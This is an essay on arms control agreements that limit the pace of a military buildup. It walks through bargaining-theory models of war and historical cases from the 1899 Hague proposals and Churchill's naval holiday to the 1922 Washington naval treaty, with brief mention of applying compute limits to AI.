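# Arms control that limits the rate of buildup, from the naval treaties to AI

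## What it means to limit the rate of a buildup

Arms control means that states, usually rivals, agree to restrain their own armaments. Most agreements limit how many warships, missiles or warheads each side may have. A smaller group limits how fast each side may build or develop them. Governments have promised to start no new battleships for a number of years, to replace old ships only on a fixed timetable, to keep production under a quota, or to limit the tests that new weapons need. Diplomats proposed such limits before the First World War, wrote them into the naval treaties that followed it, and returned to them in the nuclear age. Since 2023, several proposals have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, mostly by slowing growth in the computing power that developers use to train a model.

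The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* lists three main goals of arms control: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive, and to make preparing for it cheaper. Slowing a buildup clearly serves the third goal. Whether it also makes war less likely is harder to tell, and depends on what happens between two states when one quickly gains on the other.

### The forms a limit can take

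Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define arms control as agreements "to control the research, development, production, fielding, or employment" of weapons. This list helps to distinguish limits by the stage they restrict.

A **stock cap** limits how much of something a party may hold. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took this form. Both countries could keep producing the weapons it covered as long as their totals stayed under a ceiling. A **ratio** is an agreed proportion between the parties' holdings. It also limits how much each party may hold, because in practice negotiators turn it into a separate ceiling for each one.

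A **rate cap** limits production by setting how much a party may add in a given time, either as an absolute amount (ten ships a year) or as a percentage of what the party already has. A **building holiday**, an agreed period in which no party begins a new ship of a given class, is a rate cap of zero. A **replacement schedule** caps the rate indirectly by setting when a party may replace an old ship. If a navy has twenty ships and may replace each one only after twenty years, it can begin one a year on average, even if its yards could build more.

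A **qualitative limit** restricts the size or power of each unit but not the number of units. It applies at the design stage, before production starts, and a limit on testing applies even earlier, during research and development. Some rules restrict only use. At the time of the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship, but it did not limit how many submarines a country could build.

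Most treaties combine these forms. The Washington naval treaty of 1922, for instance, set a 5:5:3 ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan, along with a building holiday, a replacement schedule and a limit on the size of each ship. Negotiators combine the forms because each has a weakness on its own. A stock cap well above present holdings lets both sides race to reach it, and a rate cap without a stock cap lets them build up to any size given enough time.

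### Who gains from a cap

Suppose that two powers hold 100 and 60 units of some weapon and want to limit its growth for the next five years. The table gives what they end up with under several rules, if each builds as much as the rule permits. (Growth of about 58 percent a year multiplies a holding by ten in five years.)

| Rule | Stronger power | Weaker power | Weaker as share of stronger | Gap |
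|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building holiday | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| Each may grow 58% a year | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 400 |
| Each may add 10 units a year | 150 | 110 | 73% | 40 |
| They may add 10 and 6 units a year | 150 | 90 | 60% | 60 |
| Stock cap of 100 each | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |

The percentage cap treats both sides alike and preserves the ratio between them, but the gap has grown from 40 units to 400. If what matters is the surplus that the stronger power can send to a second theatre, or lose in a first battle and still win the war, then the weaker power has conceded a great deal. A flat cap favours the weaker power. Ten units are a tenth of the stronger power's starting stock and a sixth of the weaker power's, so the same allowance lets the weaker power rise from 60 percent of the stronger power's stock to 73 percent in five years and 80 percent in ten.

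That assumes the weaker power can build ten units a year. Its latent capacity, meaning the yards, factories and skills that determine how fast it could build with no treaty in force, may be too small. If it can build only five a year, it ends the five years with 85 units against 150 and has slipped to 57 percent under a rule that seemed to favour it. Who gains therefore depends on both the form of the cap and what each side could have built without it. When negotiators argue over whether to write a limit in percentages or in units, they are arguing about the balance of power five years later.

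### Why speed matters in itself

The best argument for caring about the pace of a buildup, and not only where the two sides finish, comes from the theory that treats war as a failure of bargaining. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) reports that in widely used textbooks this theory has displaced the older picture of states seeking victory. War destroys things, so some division of whatever is in dispute would leave both sides better off than fighting over it. The theory tries to explain why states sometimes fight anyway.

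*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two reasons why states may fail to reach a bargain that would avoid war. They may bluff, hiding what they know about their own strength or resolve. Or they may know everything about each other and still fail because one of them can't bind itself to keep the bargain. This second reason, the commitment problem, matters here when one state is growing stronger. That state would like to promise not to exploit its later strength, but its rival can foresee that nothing will stop it from demanding more once it has that strength. If the rival's relative power will fall far enough compared with the damage a war would do, the rival does better to attack now.

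In this account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it expects no attack and judges its rival's intentions correctly. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders watched the growth of Russian military power with alarm. In principle, Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", since a stronger Russia would have pressed its interests there whatever it had promised. He claims only that this logic made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same argument to the approach of artificial superintelligence.

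Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced the argument to one inequality. In his setting two parties divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. They can't commit themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in a share, force destroys part of the flow, and the balance of power shifts over time. Let state 1 be the one that is rising. Bargaining breaks down when

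δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. B is the present value of the whole flow of benefits, 1/(1−δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state can guarantee itself at time t, for instance by fighting. If state 1 wins a war with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, fighting is worth p(1−d)/(1−δ) to state 1 and (1−p)(1−d)/(1−δ) to state 2. The left side of the inequality measures how far power shifts from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount the two states save by not fighting.

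Suppose, for illustration, that state 1 has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 percent chance from next year on. War destroys a tenth of the benefits, and δ is 0.9, so B is 10. Fighting this year is then worth 2.7 to state 1 and 6.3 to state 2, and fighting next year is worth 5.4 to state 1. The left side is 0.9 × 5.4 − 2.7 = 2.16 and the right side is 10 − 9 = 1, so there is war. The most that state 1 can credibly offer is everything this year plus whatever it could not take back later, which totals 5.14, but state 2 can get 6.3 by attacking. If state 1's chance of winning had risen only to 40 percent, the left side would be 0.54 and the two could have struck a deal.

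If only the pace changes, state 1 still climbs from 30 percent to 60, but in equal yearly steps. It can always wait and fight once it is stronger, so the most it can credibly leave state 2 is 10 minus the value of fighting at the best moment. If the climb takes three years, this comes to 6.06, still short of the 6.3 that state 2 gets by attacking at once. At four years it is 6.46, and at six years 7.05. A peaceful bargain becomes possible somewhere between three and four years, although the final balance of power is the same in every case.

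This is a clear argument for limiting a rate, but it has a weakness, which is that how slow the climb must be depends on how much the states discount the future. With δ at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same climb would have to take about 38 years. As δ approaches 1, the pace stops mattering, and Powell's condition for a single shift becomes Δ(1−d) > d, where Δ is the total rise in the chance of winning. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, any rise above 11 percentage points is then too much; if it destroys three tenths, the threshold is 43 points. The calculation also makes peace look easier to keep than it is, because it lets the rising state hand over the entire flow of benefits while it grows, which no real government could do. Slowing a shift helps governments that care a good deal more about the next few years than about the distant future. That probably describes most governments, but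 the argument has to assume it.

Suppose, crudely, that the two powers with 100 and 60 units each have a chance of winning equal to their share of the combined holdings. The weaker power starts at 37.5 percent. Under the 58 percent cap it stays there. Under the flat cap of ten units it reaches 42.3 percent after five years, and it would take more than sixty years to gain the 11 points that would worry even a perfectly patient rival. But if the weaker power had idle factories and could add 100 units in a single year without a treaty, it would jump to 61.5 percent. A rate cap has value in this account because it prevents such jumps.

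The percentage cap disturbs the balance least, but it still lets both arsenals grow tenfold, and somebody has to pay for them. Powell describes how this expense can itself lead to war. If deterring a rival forever is more expensive than trying to eliminate it, a state may prefer to attack even when power isn't shifting. A limit that holds the ratio steady while spending grows could therefore avoid the danger of a shift in power but increase the danger of a war over the expense of deterrence.

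### Bargaining over future power

Fearon noted in passing that a rising state may want to limit the sources of its own new strength, since by doing so it may avoid being attacked. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, developed this point into a theorem. In his model, two states bargain over territory and a stock of resources, and each state's share of the resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. He finds that when states can bargain over both, all equilibria are peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, provided that neither side relies on threats or promises it would not carry out.

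Some of his cases closely resemble limits on a buildup. In the eighteenth century Choiseul, the French foreign minister, restricted the rebuilding of the French navy to two thirds of the British fleet to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 addressed latent capacity. France and Germany put their coal and steel industries, which either country would need to rearm, under a common authority, so that a sustained violation of the rules would be noticed early and could not be mistaken for an accident.

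The theorem requires both sides to have complete information. The resources must be divisible and transferable, which training, morale and know-how are not, and small transfers must produce small changes in the odds. A first nuclear weapon violates that last condition because a state either has one or has none. The resources must also be useful only for fighting. When the same thing yields both wealth and power, as territory does, Chadefaux shows that war can return if the two sides discount the future differently, and he doubts that China would give up economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Third parties also complicate such transfers, since a state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is weaker against all the others. Domestic politics can complicate them too, because voters or officers may prize the weapons for their own sake and a new leader may drop the old one's promises.

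In Chadefaux's model, a transfer of resources takes effect at once and holds until the next period. This further condition matters especially for rate caps, because a state that promises not to build keeps its shipyards and can change its mind. Some of the commitment problem therefore returns as the risk of **breakout**, when a party leaves an agreement or secretly breaks it to gain a decisive lead. Scrapping a half-built hull is much closer to the transfer in the model than a pledge not to lay one down. A pledge can still work if the other side would notice a breach in time to respond.

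Noticing is at the centre of a later reply to Powell. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs arguing that economic growth rarely shifts power both far and fast, and that most such shifts come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see that investment perfectly, peace always prevails: the investor knows that a large programme would bring on an attack, and so doesn't start one. On this view preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. That makes an agreed rate, with some way of checking it, more than a brake, because it also tells each side what next year's balance will be. (States often resist such checks for fear of exposing their own weak points, a difficulty that belongs with verification.)

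### Numbers and quality

The discussion so far has treated strength as a count of identical units. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, thought it was decisive whether states raced in numbers or in quality. He defined an arms race as "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions with conflicting purposes or mutual fears. He therefore did not count the growth of the American navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which was not a response to anyone. He argued that a race is more likely to end in war the shorter it is and the more it is a race in numbers. He believed that a race in quality tends toward parity and a stable balance, and even suggested that one might be a very desirable form of competition between the United States and the Soviet Union.

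Huntington listed thirteen arms races since 1840. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor added a table of how each had gone, drawing on Charles Fairbanks and others. In the table, five races ended in war after about five years on average, three ended through arms control after about ten, and four petered out after about twenty. The table lists four of the five that ended in war as races in numbers alone and the fifth as a mixture.

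The pattern fits the thesis but is weak evidence for it. The five races that ended in war involved only two wars. One ended in the First World War and the other four in the Second, and Germany took part in three of those four. War also cuts a race short, so these races may have been brief because they ended in war, rather than the other way round. Two of the six races classed in the table as purely quantitative petered out after twenty years each.

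If Huntington was nevertheless right, a cap on numbers has some value even when rivals respond by improving each unit, because it moves them into the safer kind of race. Critics of such caps see this response as the reason they fail, since money and engineers that can't go into more ships go into better ones. If the power with 60 units replaces them with units that are 50 percent stronger, it has the equivalent of 90 while still complying with a building limit that allows replacement.

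The effect of a limit on numbers also depends on what drives the buildup. Wohlstetter (1974) recalls the equations of Lewis Richardson, who related the rate at which one side's defence budget rises to the level of the other side's spending. In Richardson's model, a cap on numbers acts directly on the cause. Wohlstetter also describes later theorists, whose views he found perverse, who held that technical improvement drives the spiral in numbers and that each major innovation starts a new round. If they were right, a limit on numbers alone would not address the cause.

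The commitment problem is also a reason to doubt Huntington's optimism. Fleets grow only as fast as shipyards can build, and a rival can usually count the ships, but quality can jump, which is the dangerous case in Powell's inequality. Huntington's tendency toward parity may well hold over twenty years, once both sides have the new weapon, but that does little for a state that expects only its rival to have it for the next three. A rate cap that leaves quality free can therefore allow the shift it was meant to prevent. Negotiators who want to close that gap have to add a qualitative limit, which means agreeing in advance on which features of a weapon will matter.

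## Proposals to slow naval building before 1914

### Russia's freeze at the Hague, 1899

In August 1898 the Russian government invited the powers to a peace conference, chiefly to stop the steady growth of armaments. A second circular in January 1899 proposed that, for a term still to be agreed, no state would increase its army, its fleet or the budgets that paid for them. *The Limitation of Armaments* (Wehberg, 1921) reprints the drafts that Russia brought to the Hague that year and the objections they met.

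Colonel Gilinsky's draft on armies would have barred each power, for five years, from raising its military budget or keeping more troops at home in peacetime than it already had. Colonial troops were exempt. Captain Scheine's draft on navies would have had each government fix its naval budget for three years and publish in advance the tonnage it meant to build, though not the types of ship. Unlike the limit on troops, a fixed naval budget would still have let fleets grow, at whatever pace the money allowed. The naval limit was also loose, because governments could set the fixed budget above their current one, and Russia itself meant to go about 10 percent higher.

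A German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, led the attack on the army draft. He argued that the number of troops was only one part of a country's defence, along with railways, fortresses, length of service and the obligations of reservists, so that a limit on one part would settle little. His more telling objection concerned timing. German law already provided for the army to grow every year until 1902 or 1903, and a freeze would have caught it halfway. Baron Bildt, for Sweden and Norway, complained similarly that the Russian drafts treated finished modern armies and armies still in the middle of reform alike. The conference rejected Gilinsky's draft. Scheine's failed too, after delegates from Britain, France, the United States and elsewhere said that governments could not make promises about budgets that their parliaments had yet to vote. (Wehberg notes that several leading jurists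 later called this reasoning false.)

Russia also wanted to freeze the quality of weapons, but the delegates had trouble specifying which features mattered. A Russian draft on rifles set a minimum weight of four kilograms and a maximum rate of fire of 25 shots a minute. Schwarzhoff replied that several armies already carried lighter rifles, and that the rate of fire depended on the soldier as much as on the gun. On artillery, the president asked whether a state with old guns could still adopt the best existing type during a freeze. Forbidding this would lock in the state's inferiority, while allowing it would permit considerable rearmament. Only six delegations favoured letting such states catch up, and not one then voted for the freeze. On naval guns, the British admiral John Fisher added that such a rule would be hard to supervise.

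Russia asked for a freeze because it could not afford the race. According to EBSCO, its finance minister thought a ten-year moratorium would bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. Econlib quotes a historian who also traces the proposal to the minister, Count Witte, and to Russia's strained finances. A freeze preserves the current ratio of forces rather than bringing the stronger states down, but that still benefits a state that expects a worse ratio in ten years, and it frees money in the meantime. Germany was partway through an expansion it could pay for, and would have given up the growth it had planned. The conference ended by calling limits on military spending "extremely desirable" and asking governments to study the matter.

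### The Argentine-Chilean pact, 1902

In 1902 Argentina and Chile agreed to stop their naval race. They had disputed their border since the middle of the nineteenth century, and in the 1890s each kept ordering warships slightly better than the other's latest. Britain persuaded them to negotiate. The encyclopedia entry *May Pacts (1902)* describes four resulting treaties, which together set up a peaceful way to settle the remaining boundary questions and brought the two navies to rough parity.

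Under the naval convention signed on 28 May 1902, Argentina and Chile gave up the warships they had on order and promised to add no others for five years without eighteen months' notice. They also agreed to reduce their existing fleets within a year to a "just balance". The convention did not limit coastal defences, including submarines. Neither country could sell a ship to a state in a dispute with the other.

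In a second agreement, of 9 January 1903, both countries undertook to sell the ships they had under construction, Argentina's at the Ansaldo yard in Italy and Chile's at Vickers and Armstrong in England. Until a sale went through, the ships were at the disposal of the British king, whom the 1902 treaty had made arbitrator, and the builders could not deliver them to anyone without his order. The agreement barred both countries from ever adding these ships to their fleets, even with eighteen months' notice. To balance the ships already in service, Chile disarmed the battleship *Capitán Prat* and Argentina disarmed the *Garibaldi* and the *Pueyrredón*. Under the agreement, the disarmed ships had to lie moored in port with a caretaker crew, after their coal, ammunition, light guns, torpedoes, searchlights and boats had been taken ashore.

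This agreement set a rate cap of zero and made a small cut in the existing stock. Wehberg found that both countries observed it faithfully, though some of his contemporaries thought it had required little of them. The French writer Picard called its provisions "beautiful promises" because either side could rearm its disarmed battleships after giving notice. He was right about those three ships, but he undervalued the notice. A government that has to announce its intentions a year and a half ahead gives its rival time to place its own orders, so it has little to gain from a sudden purchase.

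Three other things helped. The pacts dealt with the border at the same time as the ships, so neither country was giving up weapons while the most likely cause of war remained unresolved. Rough parity meant that neither had to accept being permanently weaker. And the most dangerous ships were in European yards, where a third party could stop their delivery, which brought the pacts close to the immediate transfer of power in Chadefaux's model. With only one case, it's hard to say which of these mattered most, though it may have been the border settlement. I suspect nobody at the time could have said either.

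The pact's five-year term ended in 1907. Alfred Fried, who wrote on the peace movement, believed that both states then resumed arming, but he could find nothing more definite. By 1908 Argentina's foreign minister was asking for money to buy arms against Brazil, which the pact had never bound. In 1913 the German navy minister, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, named the South American states among those building great fleets.

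### Britain and Germany, 1909 to 1914

The talks between Britain and Germany from 1909 to 1912 dealt with tempo, the number of large ships begun each year. Germany's navy laws fixed the size of its future fleet and the timetable for building it. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg was willing to discuss extending the timetable but not cutting the total, and in return he wanted a political agreement that would keep Britain neutral in a continental war. The British government thought this was too much to concede for a delay, since it would still face the same fleet a few years later. Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in 1912 to try again for a settlement. The Kaiser later called the visit a "fiasco" (Maurer 2014).

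Winston Churchill, who had become First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy) in October 1911, proposed to slow naval building without a negotiated agreement. In a speech on 18 March 1912, recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13*, he announced that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, the big-gun ships that had outclassed all earlier battleships. If Germany began two a year for six years, as its law then prescribed, Britain would begin four and three in alternate years, for a total of 21 to Germany's 12. For every ship that Germany added, Britain would add two. Germany did add two ships, which raised the planned totals to 25 for Britain and 14 for Germany.

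The naval holiday applied the same rule to reductions in building. If Germany built no ships in a given year, Britain would skip its own larger quota. Churchill made the offer three times.

| Date of offer | Year of the holiday | German ships not begun | British ships not begun | Savings he claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1912 | 1913 | 3 | 5 | £6–7 million for Germany |
| March 1913 | 1914 or 1915 | 2 | 4 | none stated |
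| October 1913 | 1914 or 1915 | 2 | 4 | nearly £6 million for Germany and £12 million for Britain, over three years |

The first proposal needed neither a treaty nor much trust. Britain normally began its ships after Germany had begun its own, so it could wait to see what Germany built. A large warship took nearly three years to complete, so Britain would have time to respond if Germany started late.

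Churchill maintained that a holiday would leave relative strength unchanged. In his speech of March 1913, in Hansard's *Mr. Churchill's Statement*, he forecast that in 1920 Britain would have 41 of the newest and most powerful dreadnoughts built or building and Germany 24, excluding ships from the colonies and Dominions. If both countries skipped one year's quota, the figures would be 37 and 22. The ratio would barely change, from 1.71 to 1.68, but Britain's lead would fall from 17 ships to 15. Churchill had told the Commons a year earlier that in war fleets are measured by subtraction, not by percentages, and by that measure Germany stood to gain slightly.

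The effect on older ships, by contrast, would have favored Britain. It had a large lead in pre-dreadnought battleships, and Churchill said that every additional new German ship hastened the decline in their value. A year without new ships would have slowed that decline. Neither effect would have been large in a single year, but repeated holidays would have made both more important.

German newspapers objected first on behalf of the shipyards. *Churchill's Big Speech* (Manawatu Times, 1913) carried a report from Berlin that the German press thought the plan Utopian. Some papers said it would close German yards that were already short of work, while British yards used the year to catch up on their backlog. The suspicion about the backlog had some basis, since Churchill had just told the Commons that congestion in British yards was delaying the naval programme. Maurer adds that officials in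 Berlin feared unemployment and unrest. Tirpitz said Germany had sometimes begun a ship early just to keep work at the yards steady.

Churchill replied in a speech at Manchester on 18 October 1913 that ships already begun would keep every country's yards busy through a one-year pause, and that armament firms "must be the servants and not the masters" (Papers Past, *The "Naval Holiday"*). The argument about shipyard work was fair for one year but weaker for a longer holiday. He also did not address work for third countries. British builders had many foreign customers, as Churchill liked to point out, and his offer would have let them keep building warships for those customers while German slipways stood empty.

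Ships paid for by other parts of the British Empire raised a related difficulty. The Malay States were paying for one battleship and Canada was debating three, in addition to Britain's own programme. In March 1913 Churchill conceded that Germans could fairly ask how they could accept a holiday while the Dominions built. He replied that a one-year arrangement could cover the whole Empire. At Manchester, however, he counted four British ships to Germany's two "apart from the Canadian ships or their equivalent", which left it unclear whether work on those additional ships would stop too.

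The deepest objection to a pause was that it would keep Germany in second place, although Tirpitz did not object to second place itself. In February 1914, according to The Spectator (1914), he told a Reichstag committee that a ratio of sixteen British ships to ten German was still acceptable, but that a "holiday year" could not be realised. A holiday would have interrupted his building timetable, which a ratio let him keep. Maurer shows that this worried Tirpitz because he feared Churchill's plan would strengthen the Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases and had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912, and the treasury officials who wanted to cut the navy's budget. The Kaiser objected to any foreign say over the size of his fleet, and sent Churchill word that such a holiday "would only be possible between allies".

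Other navies were a further complication. Tirpitz complained that France and Russia, which were allied, together spent far more than Germany on new ships. By 1913 Churchill accepted that neither Britain nor Germany could pause building for a year unless the other powers did too. He hoped that an Austrian pause would ease the pressure on Italy to build, and that a pause by both would do the same for France and Britain. This made the offer more realistic but less simple, because a plan that had not required negotiation now depended on talks among all the great powers.

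In public, German ministers said that they had received no formal proposal. Maurer calls this disingenuous, since Berlin was privately asking London to stop mentioning the subject. Many people in Britain also wanted it dropped. The British ambassador in Berlin thought that a determined building programme would influence Germany more than another offer, and an opposition member called Churchill's position undignified (Hansard, 1913). Some suspected Churchill of playing to Liberals who disliked naval spending. Maurer believes that he was sincere, but Churchill also saw that a German refusal would be useful to him at home. In May 1914 he wrote that he expected no agreement, and that he hoped to raise the matter with Tirpitz partly because of strong feeling at home about naval spending.

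By then Churchill wanted to go to Kiel with a visiting British squadron and discuss a fuller plan, which combined the naval holiday with a limit on the size of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), smaller fleets in home waters, and mutual inspections to lessen the need for spying. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, suggested that naval attachés begin the talks instead, and the prime minister backed Grey. The squadron sailed without Churchill, and war broke out that summer.

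## The Washington treaty of 1922

### Three building programmes

Three years after the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning capital ships, largely with one another in mind. In 1916 Congress had approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers. By November 1921 one of the sixteen was complete and the other fifteen were under construction, some more than 80 percent finished. Japan's "eight-eight" programme was for eight ships of each type. One was in service, the *Mutsu* was nearly ready, four others were under construction, and Japan had gathered material for two more. Britain had begun to spend money on four successors to the *Hood*, a battle cruiser of more than 40,000 tons.

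The United States had already spent over $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships. Britain owed large war debts to American lenders and was less able to pay for a race. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, report that Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, a former head of the Royal Navy, recommended at least twelve new capital ships to keep level with the Americans. He also wanted a Pacific fleet of sixteen, which would cost £14 million a year to run. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, tried to avoid such a buildup. At the end of the war his government had cancelled three *Hood*-class ships, hoping the Americans would slow their building in return, but they did not. During the winter of 1920–21 the government reluctantly concluded that it would have to compete. Churchill suggested building about four capital ships a year for four or five years, on the model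 of his 1912 programme against Germany.

### Hughes's offer

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) contains his speech and the written proposal. He argued that governments could not regulate a competition while it continued, because each programme led to another: "There is only one adequate way out and that is to end it now." He proposed that no power begin a capital ship for at least ten years, a much larger version of Churchill's one-year naval holiday. The three main naval powers would also scrap nearly all the capital ships they were building and many of their older ones.

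| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships given up | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships scrapped | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total tonnage | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Share of that tonnage in new ships | 73% | 29% | 64% |
| Capital ships kept | 18 | 22 | 10 |

Japan would also abandon eight ships that it had planned but not begun. According to the Associated Press's *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921), the plan meant scrapping 66 ships totaling 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes the four planned British ships, which are not among the 66.

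At the Hague in 1899, Germany had objected to a freeze that would catch its army halfway through an expansion. In 1921 the United States proposed a freeze while it was halfway through the largest naval expansion, and it offered to give up more new tonnage than Britain and Japan combined. This made the offer hard to dismiss as a trick to lock in an advantage. Britain, by contrast, would lose mainly ships it would soon have had to replace anyway.

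### What the powers signed

France and Italy had joined the talks, and the five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It took effect in August 1923. The treaty kept Hughes's ten-year holiday, his limit of 35,000 tons per capital ship and his rules on the age at which ships could be replaced, but changed much of the rest of his proposal.

| | Hughes's offer (US / Britain / Japan) | Treaty (US / Britain / Japan) |
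|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, total tons | 500,000 / 500,000 / 300,000 | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, total tons | 80,000 / 80,000 / 48,000 | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers, total tons | 450,000 / 450,000 / 270,000 | No limit |
| Submarines, total tons | 90,000 / 90,000 / 54,000 | No limit |
| Warships built for foreign navies | Forbidden | Allowed within the treaty's size limits |
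| Parts made before a replacement was authorised | Forbidden | No rule |

The treaty also gave France and Italy 175,000 tons of capital ships and 60,000 tons of carriers each.

The ceiling for capital ships, which The Spectator (1921) had reported as 500,000 tons when Hughes made his offer, rose because of a dispute over one ship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes had put it on the scrapping list as unfinished, but Japan hurried to complete it and insisted on keeping it. The *Mutsu* carried 16-inch guns and was faster than any American battleship, so the United States and Britain wanted something in return. The United States completed two ships of the *West Virginia* class and scrapped two older ones. Britain built two new ships of up to 35,000 tons and scrapped four. Japan gave up the old *Settsu*. A plan to stop building at once thus led to five additional modern ships because one was nearly finished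 on the day of the offer. *Smaller Navies*, a newspaper report of December 1921, described the revised figures as a three-power bargain that still depended on France and Italy.

France had wanted a battle fleet as large as Japan's. It had no large building programme to bargain with and could not easily afford one, so it gave way on capital ships but refused any limit on the total tonnage of smaller vessels. When France ratified the treaty, it declared that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each power's maritime interests and could not extend to other kinds of ship. Britain also wanted more cruisers than Hughes's ratio allowed. The powers therefore settled for a qualitative limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns on any other warship, which allowed the cruiser race that followed.

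The loss of the rule on parts mattered less, but it directly affected breakout. Hughes had proposed barring governments from making sections of hull, engines or guns before they had authorised a replacement ship, and requiring them to give the other powers a list of such parts. Without that rule, a navy could shorten the time between laying a keel and finishing the ship by making parts in advance.

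### The main terms

The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, published in full by His Majesty's Stationery Office in 1924, barred any capital ship from exceeding 35,000 tons or carrying a gun larger than 16 inches. It measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. A navy whose ships had to carry a lot of fuel for long voyages was therefore not at a disadvantage.

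The building holiday ran for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day of Hughes's speech, but Britain could still lay down its two new ships in 1922 and the United States could finish the two it had under way. France and Italy, which had built little during the war, could each begin new tonnage in 1927 and 1929. Any power could also immediately replace a ship lost by accident.

After the holiday, a power could replace a capital ship twenty years after its completion and lay the new ship's keel after seventeen, which allowed three years for construction. The treaty set out, year by year, how many ships the three largest navies could begin and how many they had to scrap. For France and Italy it gave tonnages, and both reserved the right to divide their allotment among ships as they liked, provided that no ship exceeded 35,000 tons.

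Refits were harder to limit, because a navy that could not build a new battleship might rebuild an old one until it was nearly new. The treaty allowed changes only for defence against air and submarine attack, such as thicker decks or hull bulges to absorb torpedo explosions, and these could add at most 3,000 tons to each ship. It forbade changes to side armour or to the size, number and general mounting of the main guns, though France and Italy could improve their armour and guns within limits. Across eighteen American ships, the allowance came to as much as 54,000 tons, more than the weight of a new battleship. The United States and Japan used it extensively, but Britain did not. Goldstein and Maurer note that by the early 1930s many American officers thought their fleet was better than Britain's, and that British officials complained of American violations.

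The treaty capped each navy's total carrier tonnage and the size of each ship, but it imposed no building holiday for carriers, so a navy could reach its cap at any pace. The powers probably allowed this because a freeze at existing strength would have left them with almost no carriers. A carrier could normally weigh no more than 27,000 tons, and the caps allowed five of that size each for the United States and Britain and three for Japan. Each power could instead build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total, and could convert capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty classed all carriers existing or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so their owners could replace them at any age.

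The treaty also froze bases in the Pacific, in effect a rate cap of zero. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases, add repair facilities or strengthen coast defences on specified islands. The freeze covered the United States' Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. It also covered Hong Kong and Britain's islands east of 110°E, which left Britain free to fortify Singapore, and Japan's outlying islands, such as the Kuriles, the Bonins and Formosa.

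The treaty was to last at least until 31 December 1936. A party that wanted it to end then had to give notice two years earlier, and after that date any party could end it on two years' notice. One country's notice would end it for all of them. The parties would then have to meet within a year. During the notice period they all remained bound, so a power that intended to build more would have to wait two years and then spend about three more years on its first ship. That gave the others much more warning than the eighteen months in the Argentine-Chilean pact. (Nobody else could start early either, so the notice gave rivals time to plan and gather material rather than a head start.)

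### How the stock cap and the rate cap fit together

If Britain and the United States built only ships of the maximum size, 35,000 tons, their ceilings of 525,000 tons would allow them 15 ships each. If each ship had to last twenty years, each navy could build an average of 0.75 ships a year. Japan's 315,000 tons would allow 9 ships, or 0.45 a year, and France's 175,000 tons would allow 5, or 0.25 a year. A navy could build more ships by making them smaller, but not more tonnage. Britain and the United States could each build an average of 26,250 tons a year, and Japan 15,750.

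Each cap prevented something the other allowed. With only a stock cap, a rich navy could replace its fleet with better ships after ten years, and its rivals would have to follow or fall behind. The twenty-year rule prevented this. The stock cap required each new ship to replace an old one, so a six-ship advantage over Japan would stay the same size.

The treaty's replacement tables, however, allowed a much less even pace. The building holiday delayed replacements that the seventeen-year rule would otherwise have permitted from 1928, and the powers scheduled that backlog for the 1930s.

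| Keels allowed | 1931 | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 | 1936 | 1937 | 1938 | 1939 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Britain | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

This is 1.67 ships a year for the two largest navies and one a year for Japan, more than twice the long-run average. If the same rules had continued, the first of these ships, completed in 1934, would have been due for a replacement keel in 1951, leaving nothing to lay down from 1940 to 1950. A shipyard would have had ten nearly empty years, then nine busy ones, then eleven empty ones.

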